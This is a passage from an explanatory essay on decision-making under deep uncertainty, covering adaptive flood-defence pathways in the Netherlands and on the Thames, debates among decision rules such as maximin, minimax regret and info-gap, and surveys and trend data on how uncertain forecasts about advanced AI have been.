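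E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where B is the value of building late and E means the average over the possible outcomes. In the first term the town chooses after hearing the news, and in the second it chooses before. The difference is never negative, since the town can always ignore the news, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

The net gain from waiting is smaller, at 45 − 20 = 25, because waiting has a cost. Fisher argued that quasi-option value was equivalent to the option value in investment theory. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth once the site is preserved, while option value measures the net value of preserving it. Here they differ by 10, the cost of the delay.

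In this example, waiting is better as long as it costs less than £60 million. If waiting costs £10 million, building at once is better only if the chance of good news is above six in seven, or about 86%. The OECD adds that uncertainty and irreversibility justify delay only if there is also an opportunity to learn. If the town learns nothing about the boats during the year, it will have spent £10 million without any benefit.

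The same reasoning can favour acting early. If erosion will soon destroy the marsh, the town has to protect it now to keep the choice open. Some writers on AI policy have extended this idea and call it "radical optionality".

### When more learning does not favour waiting

The town is deciding whether to build the marina, but many decisions are about how much to do. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how people should act today if they expect to learn more before their next decision. In his simplest models, as intuition suggests, a planner who can pave farmland in two rounds should pave less in the first if she expects better information before the second.

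Two other models yielded no general answer. In one, a saver divides her wealth between spending now and investing, and expects to learn more about future returns. Spending is the irreversible choice, because she can't get the money back. Better information will let her invest her savings more wisely, which is a reason to save more. It will also make her better off on average, which is a reason to spend more today. The result depends on her relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly people dislike proportional risks to their wealth. The prospect of learning leads her to save more if this measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference at exactly 1.

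In the other model, a company orders machines now and hires workers later, after learning more about the price of its product. It may order more machines or fewer, depending partly on how easily workers can replace them.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the case for flexibility holds more widely than Epstein's work had led economists to think. They argued that others had mistaken sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the two real exceptions were "somewhat special and probably not empirically important". Fisher was defending a result that was partly his own, but that doesn't affect the logical point about the conditions.

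Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use may cause damage that scientists will understand better later. They found that expected scientific progress justifies cutting its use early only if people's prudence, meaning how strongly they save against future risks, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. So a government that expects to know more in ten years cannot decide from that alone whether to restrict something today.

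These models all rely on probabilities, which people facing deep uncertainty may not have. In the pathways method, planners still consider how an early action can open or close later ones, but they base the plan on the conditions in which each action fails.

### Adaptive policymaking

Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave published a procedure called adaptive policymaking in 2001. It developed from assumption-based planning, but planners can use it to design a new policy as well as to test an existing one. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure in five steps. Planners set objectives, assemble a basic plan, protect it with immediate actions, choose signposts and triggers, and prepare a response for each trigger.

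The procedure sorts the actions by purpose, and it covers opportunities as well as threats. For the town with the dike, they might look like this:

| Type of action | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Taken at the start* | | |
| Mitigating | Reduce a likely harm from the plan | Build new steps to the beach where the dike will block the path |
| Hedging | Spread or reduce an uncertain harm | Insure the lowest street in case the dike leaks |
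| Seizing | Use a likely opportunity | Build while the coast road is closed for repairs anyway |
| Shaping | Make success more likely | Sign a long maintenance contract |
| *Prepared for a trigger* | | |
| Defensive | Protect the plan without changing it | Put up temporary barriers after a bad storm season |
| Corrective | Adjust the plan | Raise the dike |
| Capitalising | Use a new opportunity to improve the plan | Raise the dike sooner if the government offers a grant |
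| Reassessment | Start again because the main assumptions no longer hold | Consider moving the lowest streets inland |

Haasnoot and colleagues found the procedure too general. It does not help planners decide in what order to act, or whether to hedge against a danger now or only monitor it.

### Tipping points and the pathways map

Marjolijn Haasnoot and other Dutch researchers had meanwhile developed adaptation pathways, which deal mainly with the order of actions. The method starts from adaptation tipping points, the conditions in which an action no longer meets the plan's objectives. Unlike a climate tipping point, an adaptation tipping point need not involve sudden or permanent change in nature. If the town's dike meets the safety standard until the sea has risen by 0.60 metres, that rise is its tipping point.

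The dike's "sell-by date" is the year the sea reaches that level, which depends on the scenario. It is 60 years away if the sea rises 10 millimetres a year, and 30 years away if it rises 20 millimetres a year. Analysts calculate the date for many scenarios and need only a rough answer, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

They then draw a map that looks like a metro plan. Each action is a line running from left to right through time. The line ends at a terminal station when the action reaches its tipping point, and transfer stations show which other actions are available. Any route that keeps meeting the objectives is a pathway.

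In the example that Haasnoot and colleagues give, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can replace it with one of four actions:

- Actions A and D both work for the full 100 years in every scenario.
- Action B lasts only about five years, after which planners have to transfer to A, C or D.
- Action C lasts 100 years in most scenarios, but in one called X it fails and planners have to transfer to A, B or D.

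The map has nine pathways, and a scorecard beside it compares their costs and side effects. Planners who choose C are betting that X won't arrive, but they can see beforehand what they would switch to if it did.

The 2013 paper combined the map with the signposts, triggers and prepared responses of adaptive policymaking. The result, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, is still a common method for deep uncertainty, according to Pei and colleagues.

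### Pathways for the IJsselmeer

Two-thirds of the Netherlands is vulnerable to flooding from the sea or large rivers. In 2007 the government set up a commission on preventing future disasters. Its advice led to a Delta Act and the Delta Programme, which is responsible for flood protection and freshwater supply. The programme's chair said in 2010 that it sought to maximise flexibility and avoid "lock-in", meaning early choices that close off later ones.

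Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method on one of the programme's problems, the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the country in dry periods. Success meant no floods for 100 years, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature. The scenarios had the sea rising by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and the population, then 16 million, falling to 12 million or growing to 24 million. The team estimated when each action would stop being sufficient:

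| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the current lake level more flexibly | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
| Send more Rhine water to the lake in droughts | 2040 | Little or none |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing structures | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | Small |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | Small |
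| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Large |
| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |

People with different values preferred different pathways. The team sketched three outlooks, held by people who trusted government to control the water, people who put nature and fairness first, and people who relied on markets and technology. Their preferred pathways partly overlapped, and all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step. They needed to settle their disagreement only where the pathways divided, years later.

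The resulting plan started with flexible lake levels and more efficient water use. The country would not need to raise the lake substantially before about 2080. To keep that option open, the government could restrict building on land outside the dikes now, and design replacement sluices to work with a higher or lower lake. It could also pay for research into hardier crops. A dry year would be a good time to propose bigger changes, because the public would be more likely to support them.

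The sell-by dates were rough because no model of the delta was fast enough to run the necessary scenarios, so the team relied on expert judgement and earlier studies. It first estimated that current policy would be enough for about 30 years. Newer model results raised this to about 50 years for the stated standard of one shortage in ten years, because the original pathways were in effect meeting a much stricter standard. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose, and without a clear target planners cannot tell when an action has failed.

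The Delta Programme included the case in its guide to "adaptive delta management" and began to develop its own pathways. The real programme was harder to map because it covers several regions whose pathways affect one another.

### Setting the trigger before the tipping point

If the town starts work on a new dike when the old one reaches its tipping point, it will be unprotected until the work is finished. The trigger therefore has to come earlier, by as much as the sea will rise during the lead time:

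trigger = tipping point − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose the dike fails its standard at 0.60 metres of sea-level rise and takes 15 years to replace. If the sea rises 10 millimetres a year, it will rise 0.15 metres in that time, so the trigger is 0.45 metres. At 20 millimetres a year it will rise 0.30 metres, and the trigger drops to 0.30 metres. A longer lead time also lowers the trigger. If objections and planning inquiries stretch the replacement to 30 years, the trigger is 0.30 metres even at 10 millimetres a year.

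The town has to choose a trigger without knowing how fast the sea will rise. If it chooses 0.45 metres and the sea then rises 20 millimetres a year, the old dike will reach its tipping point after seven and a half years, and the town will remain below its safety standard for another seven and a half years. If it chooses 0.30 metres and the sea rises at the slower rate, the new dike will be ready 15 years before anyone needs it. The town can compare the cost of an idle dike with the risk of a flood, even if experts can't agree on which rate is more likely. The same arithmetic applies to AI, with a measured capability in place of the sea level.

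### False alarms and late detection

A trigger also depends on a signpost that planners can measure. Sea level, population and land use change gradually, so planners can follow them fairly easily. Peak river flows are much harder to use because they vary so much from year to year, and the records are so short, that a change in the climate may not show up in time.

Suppose a town on a river watches for floods of a size that used to come once every 50 years on average. It could start strengthening its defences after one such flood in a decade, or wait for two. The results below assume that floods in different years are independent.

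| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm in a decade if nothing has changed | Chance of detection in a decade if such floods have become twice as common |
|---|---|---|
| One flood | 18% | 34% |
| Two floods | 2% | 6% |

If the town waits for two floods before acting, it avoids almost every false alarm but will probably miss a doubling of the danger for decades. Acting after one flood makes detection more likely but false alarms much more common. No threshold removes this trade-off, and the town can escape it only by finding a less erratic signpost or by shortening its lead time, so that it can detect the change later and still act in time.

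Haasnoot and two colleagues returned to this problem in a 2018 paper on designing monitoring systems that detect signals for adaptation. The 2013 case had already used the area of farmland and the crops grown on it as a possible trigger for changes in water demand, because both change slowly and are easy to measure. But this kind of signpost can miss the most important danger. For example, the number of people living behind a dike is easy to count but doesn't help predict the next storm.

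### The Thames Estuary

Thames Estuary 2100, London's plan for its tidal defences, was the first British flood strategy to put climate adaptation at its core, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The environment ministry approved it in 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that the plan assumed the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100 but allowed for up to 2.7 metres. The plan covered 1.25 million people and property worth £200 billion.

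Every five years the Environment Agency, which runs the plan, checks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people and properties on the floodplain. It reviews the whole plan every ten years (Environment Agency, *Taking an adaptive approach*, 2023). The plan gives its deadlines as dates, which the reviews can change.

The largest decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that the Environment Agency closes against very high tides. The barrier will reach its practical limit before the sea is high enough to flow over it. As the sea rises, the agency has to close the gates more often, and its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* warns that too many closures would leave too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Higher river walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more tides. The agency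 also plans to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods, which would make it last longer.

The first full review, described in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, changed several parts of the plan:

| Part of the plan | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose what will replace or improve the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
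| Have that choice in operation | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Planning time for defences downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Options for the barrier | Two favourites | All still open |

The agency had favoured upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. It reopened the other options, including a barrier further downstream at Gravesend Reach, because the options' costs and benefits had become much more similar. This is a good argument for having delayed the choice, since the economic case for both favourites later weakened.

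The agency wanted more time for planning and approval, so it moved the decision on the barrier ten years earlier and kept the same operating date. This increased the time between decision and operation from 20 years to 30. If the sea level rises 10 millimetres a year, ten extra years of lead time would lower a trigger by 0.10 metres. Monitoring only the river would not have shown the need for this correction.

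The history of London's barrier supports the longer estimate. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke points out that London got its barrier 31 years after the 1953 flood. She also criticises the agency's "wait-and-see attitude". The agency replied that it already uses the higher official scenario for sea-level rise, will reassess the options by 2030 and will decide by 2040.

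The 2070 date may already be too late. The agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page on 6 August 2026. Eleven days later, *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (RIA Novosti, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that climate change means London will need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned. If that moves the date from 2070 to 2050, and the work still takes 30 years from the decision, the agency should have decided in 2020. It would now have to shorten the work or keep the present barrier safe for longer. Planners can notice such an error through regular reviews, but they can't recover the lead time already lost.

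### How deferral can lock in the easy first step

A pathways map can make postponing a large action look easier than it is. When Haasnoot and colleagues drew their map of the IJsselmeer, they removed routes that began with one of the large actions, because the country might never need it and could take it later anyway. But if the government starts with small improvements and lets developers build along the shore, raising the lake will flood more property in 2080 than it would today. Farmers who rely on the improved water supply may also plant crops that need more water. The large action would still be on the map, but it would be more expensive and face more opposition.

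Restrictions on building are meant to prevent this, but landowners lose the right to build now, while the benefit may come only after 2080, and only in some scenarios. A government under pressure could easily adopt the cheap first step and drop the restrictions. It would then have deferred the decision without keeping the option open. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it an advantage that planners can show politicians how long a decision can wait. But officials who feign flexibility can use the same information to justify delay, as Lempert and colleagues warned.

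Keeping options open on the Thames also depends on people outside the Environment Agency. The agency has asked for riverside strategies by 2030 and wants councils to build them into their local plans. But it owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, according to a 2023 agency press release. Landowners and other bodies are responsible for much of the work on raising the rest, and they have their own budgets and reasons to wait.

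## The dispute over whether robust choices are rational (1951 to today)

Planners who use robust decision making or adaptive pathways can act without agreeing on probabilities. Many economists and philosophers object that a rational person estimates the odds, however roughly, and picks the plan with the best average result. The argument took shape around 1951, when mathematicians and economists were proposing rules for choosing without probabilities. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), written at RAND, compared such rules by the axioms, or basic principles of consistent choice, that each one satisfies.

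### The case for rough probabilities

If P(f) is the probability of future *f* and V(p, f) is the value of plan *p* in it, the orthodox choice is the plan with the highest expected value:

EV(p) = the sum, over all futures, of P(f) × V(p, f)

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle all the probabilities. He still advises policymakers to use their best guesses: "do your best with probabilities and values" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022, *Tough enough*).

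One argument for this view is that people cannot avoid taking a position on the odds. Suppose the coastal town puts the chance of slow sea-level rise at 15% and chooses the extendable dike over the low one. It is then acting as if the chance of fast rise were above about 7.4%, so it might as well state that figure and check it against the evidence. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow doubted that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was of much use, since people seemed to react to both in about the same way (quoted in Ellsberg 1961, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*).

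Another argument is about consistency. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, a measure of how good the outcomes are. One axiom, transitivity, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Someone who instead prefers C to A would pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and would end up with C again, but less money.

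Critics mostly attack a different axiom, called independence. It requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble that might give you A to the same gamble with B in place of A. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that disputes the standard argument, treats the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial.

Ellsberg's own example is harder to reconcile with the orthodox view. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black were less likely. But the same people would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely. No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. An orthodox theorist can call this a common mistake, while others think it is reasonable to prefer known odds.

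Planners worry, more practically, that the plan that looks best under their best-guess probabilities may be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out.

### Six rules and three dikes

The table sets out the main alternatives, where *c* is the lowest acceptable score and R(p, f) is a plan's regret. The low dike scores 10 with no sea-level rise, 5 with slow rise and −10 with fast rise. In the same order, the high dike scores 4, 6 and 8, and the extendable dike scores 8, 8 and 5.

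| Rule | Choose the plan with | The town's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | the highest average V(p, f) | Extendable, with 7 |
| Maximin | the highest minimum V(p, f) | Extendable, with 5 |
| Hurwicz's rule | the highest w × (maximum V) + (1 − w) × (minimum V), for a chosen weight w from 0 to 1 | Extendable, unless w is above 0.88 |
| Minimax regret | the lowest maximum R(p, f) | Extendable, with 3 |
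| Robust satisficing | V(p, f) ≥ c in the largest share of futures | Extendable, if c is 5 |
| Info-gap | the largest distance h such that V(p, f) ≥ c in every future within h of the best guess | Depends on the guess |

Leonid Hurwicz published his rule in 1951 for people with too little evidence to support probabilities, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The rule's weight, *w*, expresses how optimistic they are.

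The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin in the 1940s. It can be extremely cautious. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) illustrates this with four envelopes, of which you may open one. The first contains $201 or $202. The second contains either $2 or one of several amounts between about $100,000 and $500 million. The third holds at most $786, and the fourth holds exactly $200. Under maximin you take the first envelope, because no other guarantees as much. Under minimax regret you take the second, because choosing it means missing out on at most $784, far less than with any other envelope. Cai likewise finds that maximin is often too conservative for climate policy and that minimax regret is less so.

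### An option nobody wants

Minimax regret also has a weakness. Suppose the town could also move its seafront inland now, which would score −10, 0 and 16. Moving is the best plan if the sea rises fast, so the regrets, in brackets, change.

| Plan | No rise | Slow rise | Fast rise | Maximum regret with three plans | Maximum regret with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dike | 10 (0) | 5 (3) | −10 (26) | 18 | 26 |
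| High dike | 4 (6) | 6 (2) | 8 (8) | 6 | 8 |
| Extendable dike | 8 (2) | 8 (0) | 5 (11) | 3 | 11 |
| Move inland | −10 (20) | 0 (8) | 16 (0) | – | 20 |

The town now switches from the extendable dike to the high one, although neither dike has changed and the town still does not want to move. Yet if it compared the plans in pairs, it would choose the extendable dike every time, because that plan would have the lower maximum regret: 2 against 15 for the low dike, 3 against 4 for the high dike, and 11 against 18 for moving. A contractor who builds high dikes could therefore win the job by proposing a fourth plan that nobody supports.

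Many theorists think a rational choice should not depend on irrelevant options in this way. Maximin and a fixed minimum score of 5 both meet this requirement, since the extendable dike's worst score is 5 whatever the other options are.

In 2003, Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended the use of regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives they had. This is a fair point about politics. If the sea rises fast, residents may well ask why the town did not move when it could.

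But the list of options often depends partly on who happened to take part in drawing it up. Helgeson describes a 2007 study of water supply in southern California that compared 24 strategies. The analysts counted their main strategy as failing in any future where another strategy did better by more than a set amount. Adding a twenty-fifth strategy to the comparison could have turned some of the main strategy's successes into failures without changing how much water anyone received.

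### The quarrel over info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for planners who have a best guess but no idea how wrong it could be. In *Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, Ben-Haim (2020) contrasts it with optimising, in which the planner picks the plan that does best if the guess is right. A planner using info-gap theory sets an acceptable result and asks how wrong the guess could be before each plan fell short of that result.

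Suppose the town's best guess is that the sea will rise 50 centimetres. The extendable dike gives acceptable results for any rise between 10 and 90 centimetres, so its margin is 40 centimetres. The high dike gives acceptable results between 30 and 200 centimetres (below 30, it wastes too much money), so its margin is 20 centimetres, and the town picks the extendable dike.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, objected that info-gap is maximin under another name. The town's choice can be described as a game in which it picks a plan and a margin, and the worst future within that margin then occurs. The town scores the size of the margin if the plan is still acceptable, and zero if it isn't. If the town maximises its worst score, it arrives at exactly the info-gap answer.

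His other objection, which matters more in practice, is that the town's analysis depends only on futures near its guess. The town would make the same choice whether the sea could rise by at most one metre or by three. If the guess had been 70 centimetres instead of 50, the margins would have been 20 for the extendable dike and 40 for the high one, and the town would have chosen the high dike. Under severe uncertainty, a guess could easily be wrong by more than that. Sniedovich argues that planners have no reason to focus on futures near a poor guess, and that if they have a good one, the uncertainty is not severe. In his online *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), he called the theory "voodoo decision theory".

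Ben-Haim (2010) replied that someone using maximin must first say how wrong the guess could be, which an info-gap planner does not need to know. Even when both know it, they can choose differently, because the plan with the best worst case may still be unacceptable in that case, while another plan stays acceptable over a wider range of errors. He conceded that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as maximin by assuming a suitable range of errors. Both men are right about maximin, because Sniedovich built a special payoff that makes the two rules match, while Ben-Haim compared them using the same payoffs.

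Ben-Haim answered the charge of looking only near the guess by saying that the margin usually has no upper limit and that nobody assumes the guess is correct. He accepted that a different guess usually changes the decision. He also cited theorems showing that, under particular conditions, widening the margin raises the probability of an acceptable result, even though the planner does not know that probability.

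Those conditions can fail. If a rise of 90 to 200 centimetres is more likely than one of 10 to 30, the high dike has the better chance of success despite its narrower margin. The method seems sensible for an engineer who trusts the estimate as a starting point, but risky for a planner who made one up because the formula requires one. Sniedovich was still publishing critical reviews in 2022. In one, he recalled that Ben-Haim had attended two of his lectures on the theory's flaws in 2007.

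### Counting votes instead of odds

In *What Makes A Good Decision*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) proposed robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice when people cannot estimate probabilities well. Mogensen and Thorstad, philosophers then at Oxford, examined whether it could guide policy on dangers such as nuclear war, climate change and AI, whose effects may last for centuries.

Mogensen and Thorstad separate a rule that defines the right choice from a procedure for deliberating. For example, always leaving for the airport an hour early is a good procedure, but being an hour early is not what makes a departure time right. People judge a procedure by its results, and nobody has yet seen the long-run results of plans made with these methods. So they think the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether the rule is reasonable in itself.

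Their defence compares it to voting. Imagine a committee in which each member holds one of the sets of probabilities that the evidence allows. Under a rule that Martin Starr proposed in 1966, each member votes for the plan with the highest expected value. Under robust satisficing, each member approves every plan whose expected value is good enough. If the town rules out no probabilities and weights them all equally, the votes for the three dikes come out roughly like this:

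| Plan | Members who rank it best | Members who expect a score of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low dike | 5% | 25% |
| High dike | 26% | 88% |
| Extendable dike | 70% | 100% |

The extendable dike wins either way. But if the builder offers it in three almost identical versions that split its first-place votes evenly, each gets about 23%, and the high dike wins Starr's vote with 26%. Robust satisficing avoids this problem because members can approve all three versions, but only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the usual practice of defining it by regret.

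They also address the objection that robust satisficing implicitly introduces probabilities. Saying that a plan does well on "more" sets of probabilities requires weighting those sets. If the weights are probabilities, averaging the sets gives a single probability for each future. In the town's case, that is one-third each, so the town is again using ordinary expected value.

One possible answer is that, when evidence is vague, the right state of belief may be the committee's whole range of views rather than any single member's, so the weights are not the chances of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will convince. They also find the charge harder to escape when analysts count futures, as is usual in robust decision making, because exactly one future will happen. Approval voting beats Starr's rule, but they allow that some other voting method, with no threshold,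 may be better still.

### Drawing up the table before choosing from it

Methods for deep uncertainty mostly help people draw up the table of actions, futures and consequences that decision theory takes as given, and Helgeson thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to this. The methods suggest new actions and sort thousands of futures into a few that matter. Someone who believes in maximizing expected value can use them for this and still apply probabilities at the end.

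In the California study, the analysts varied 16 uncertain inputs and used scenario discovery to reduce the results to three cases. The main strategy built too much supply in "Soft Landing" and too little in "Rapid Growth", and the third case covered everything else. The analysts brought in probabilities only after defining these cases. The simplification lost some accuracy, since the strategy did acceptably in 39% of the simulated futures inside "Rapid Growth", and a quarter of all its failures fell outside both named cases.

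This view removes much of the conflict, but people can make part of the choice while drawing up the table. Helgeson cites a 2017 study by Quinn and colleagues of four reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River. In one version, they judged each way of running the reservoirs by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations, separately for hydropower, farming and flood protection in Hanoi. Scoring by near-worst results is already a cautious decision rule. Quinn and colleagues found that even subtle changes in how they framed the problem could produce a very different shortlist.

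### When one future is a catastrophe

Now suppose an ice sheet might collapse and flood the town whatever it builds. The low and extendable dikes score −1,000 in that future, and the high dike, which gives people more time to leave, scores −900. With only the original three dikes to choose from, the rules now disagree:

- Under maximin, the town chooses the high dike, because −900 is the best worst case. Nothing that happens in the other three futures matters.
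- Under minimax regret, it also chooses the high dike, whose maximum regret is 6 against 100 for each of the others.
- Under robust satisficing with a minimum of 5, it keeps the extendable dike, which is acceptable in three futures out of four. No plan is acceptable in the fourth, so that future has no effect on the choice.
- Under expected value, with the earlier adviser's odds for the other three futures, it builds the low dike unless the chance of collapse is above about 3.6%.

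If the high dike also scored −1,000, a planner minimising regret would ignore the catastrophe completely, because every plan would fail equally.

As with very fast sea-level rise, much then depends on whether the town considers the collapse plausible. Maximin's axioms don't settle this. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that when outcomes in some futures are always worse than in all the others, a planner can leave those futures out without breaking the axioms that Milnor used. Sniedovich quotes advice to planners from a textbook on worst-case methods, which is to choose scenarios "among genuinely likely values". An engineer who follows that advice is judging probability, even if the only possible answers are "in" and "out". People make the same judgement when they decide how to split their effort between possible AI endgames.

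Defenders of robust methods can reply that deciding whether to include a possibility in the analysis is much easier than estimating its probability. Two experts who put the chance of collapse at 1% and 10% can agree that it should be included. Analysts can also leave probabilities until the end and ask only which ones would change the decision. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how David Robalino and Robert Lempert did this in 2000, using 1,611 simulated futures to compare a carbon tax with a tax combined with subsidies for new technology. The combination did better when there was at least a moderate chance of high climate damage and at least a moderate chance that technology markets would depart from standard economic assumptions, so policymakers did not need exact figures for either.

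For the town, the equivalent question is whether the chance of collapse is above 3.6%. That is easier to answer than what the chance is, but one expert puts it above 3.6% and the other below, so what the town builds depends on which expert it believes.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a different safeguard, which is to define catastrophe by a fixed standard. A runaway greenhouse effect that made Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, so regret is the wrong measure. A single pass mark is too crude, because plans that score 4 and −1,000 both fail. The town could add a second standard, such as requiring that most residents can escape any flood it considers plausible. If only the high dike meets this standard, the town has to build that dike or declare the collapse too unlikely to plan for.

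## How uncertain the main questions about advanced AI are (2019 to 2026)

The coastal town's choice of dike depended on whether experts could give credible odds of fast sea-level rise. People who plan for AI have the same problem with at least six questions:

- how capable AI systems will be a year from now;
- how fast rivals will copy a breakthrough;
- whether AI will speed up the research that produces better AI;
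- whether alignment methods, which developers use to make a system do what they intend, will still work on much stronger systems;
- how states will behave;
- what a good outcome would be.

Forecasters have put numbers on some of these questions for years, so planners can check how reliable such numbers have been.

### Forecasts made from 2019 to 2025

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast events, ran a tournament on AI progress in 2019. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, cites an analysis which found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance and were worse than the site's average for similar questions on other subjects. The researchers Mühlbacher and Scoblic studied a different set of AI questions on Metaculus and found better results, but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened,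 and many questions about advanced AI have no similar events to count.

Specialists' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The researchers' pooled answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked instead about automating every occupation, their pooled answers did not reach an even chance until 2116, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues warned that even pooled answers are "not an accurate guide to the answer".

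In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether debate would bring people's views closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages of discussion over four months, with incentives for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The two groups still disagreed afterward. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

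Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but one result is little evidence about which group is right about extinction, and it doesn't show how accurate the groups were on average. Still, the miss should worry anyone whose plan needs AI to progress slowly.

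The institute then started a panel to answer questions about AI regularly for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the first results, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is imminent.

### The surveys of 2026

The panel answered another set of questions in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with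 a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

People answering this question have to predict the panel's future verdict, which is confusing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed revision after readers found an error involving an earlier, similarly framed question.

The panel also predicted the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the AI testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had nearly reached the level that forecasters expected about eight months later.

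Anthropic's staff expect much faster change from AI than the American public does. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

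When the researchers put these answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% a year based on staff answers and 5.4% based on the public's. Staff have seen more of the technology, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about how capable AI will become than about how it would affect jobs.

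### Trends that broke

Forecasts based on measured trends rather than opinions can still be wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This was roughly when developers began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the next two years' gains.

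Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. Progress had sped up on three measures, but several curves fitted each one well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. These three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and progress may be slower in other areas. The fourth measure, which allows models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

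In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index. This was higher than even the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But a high score does not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

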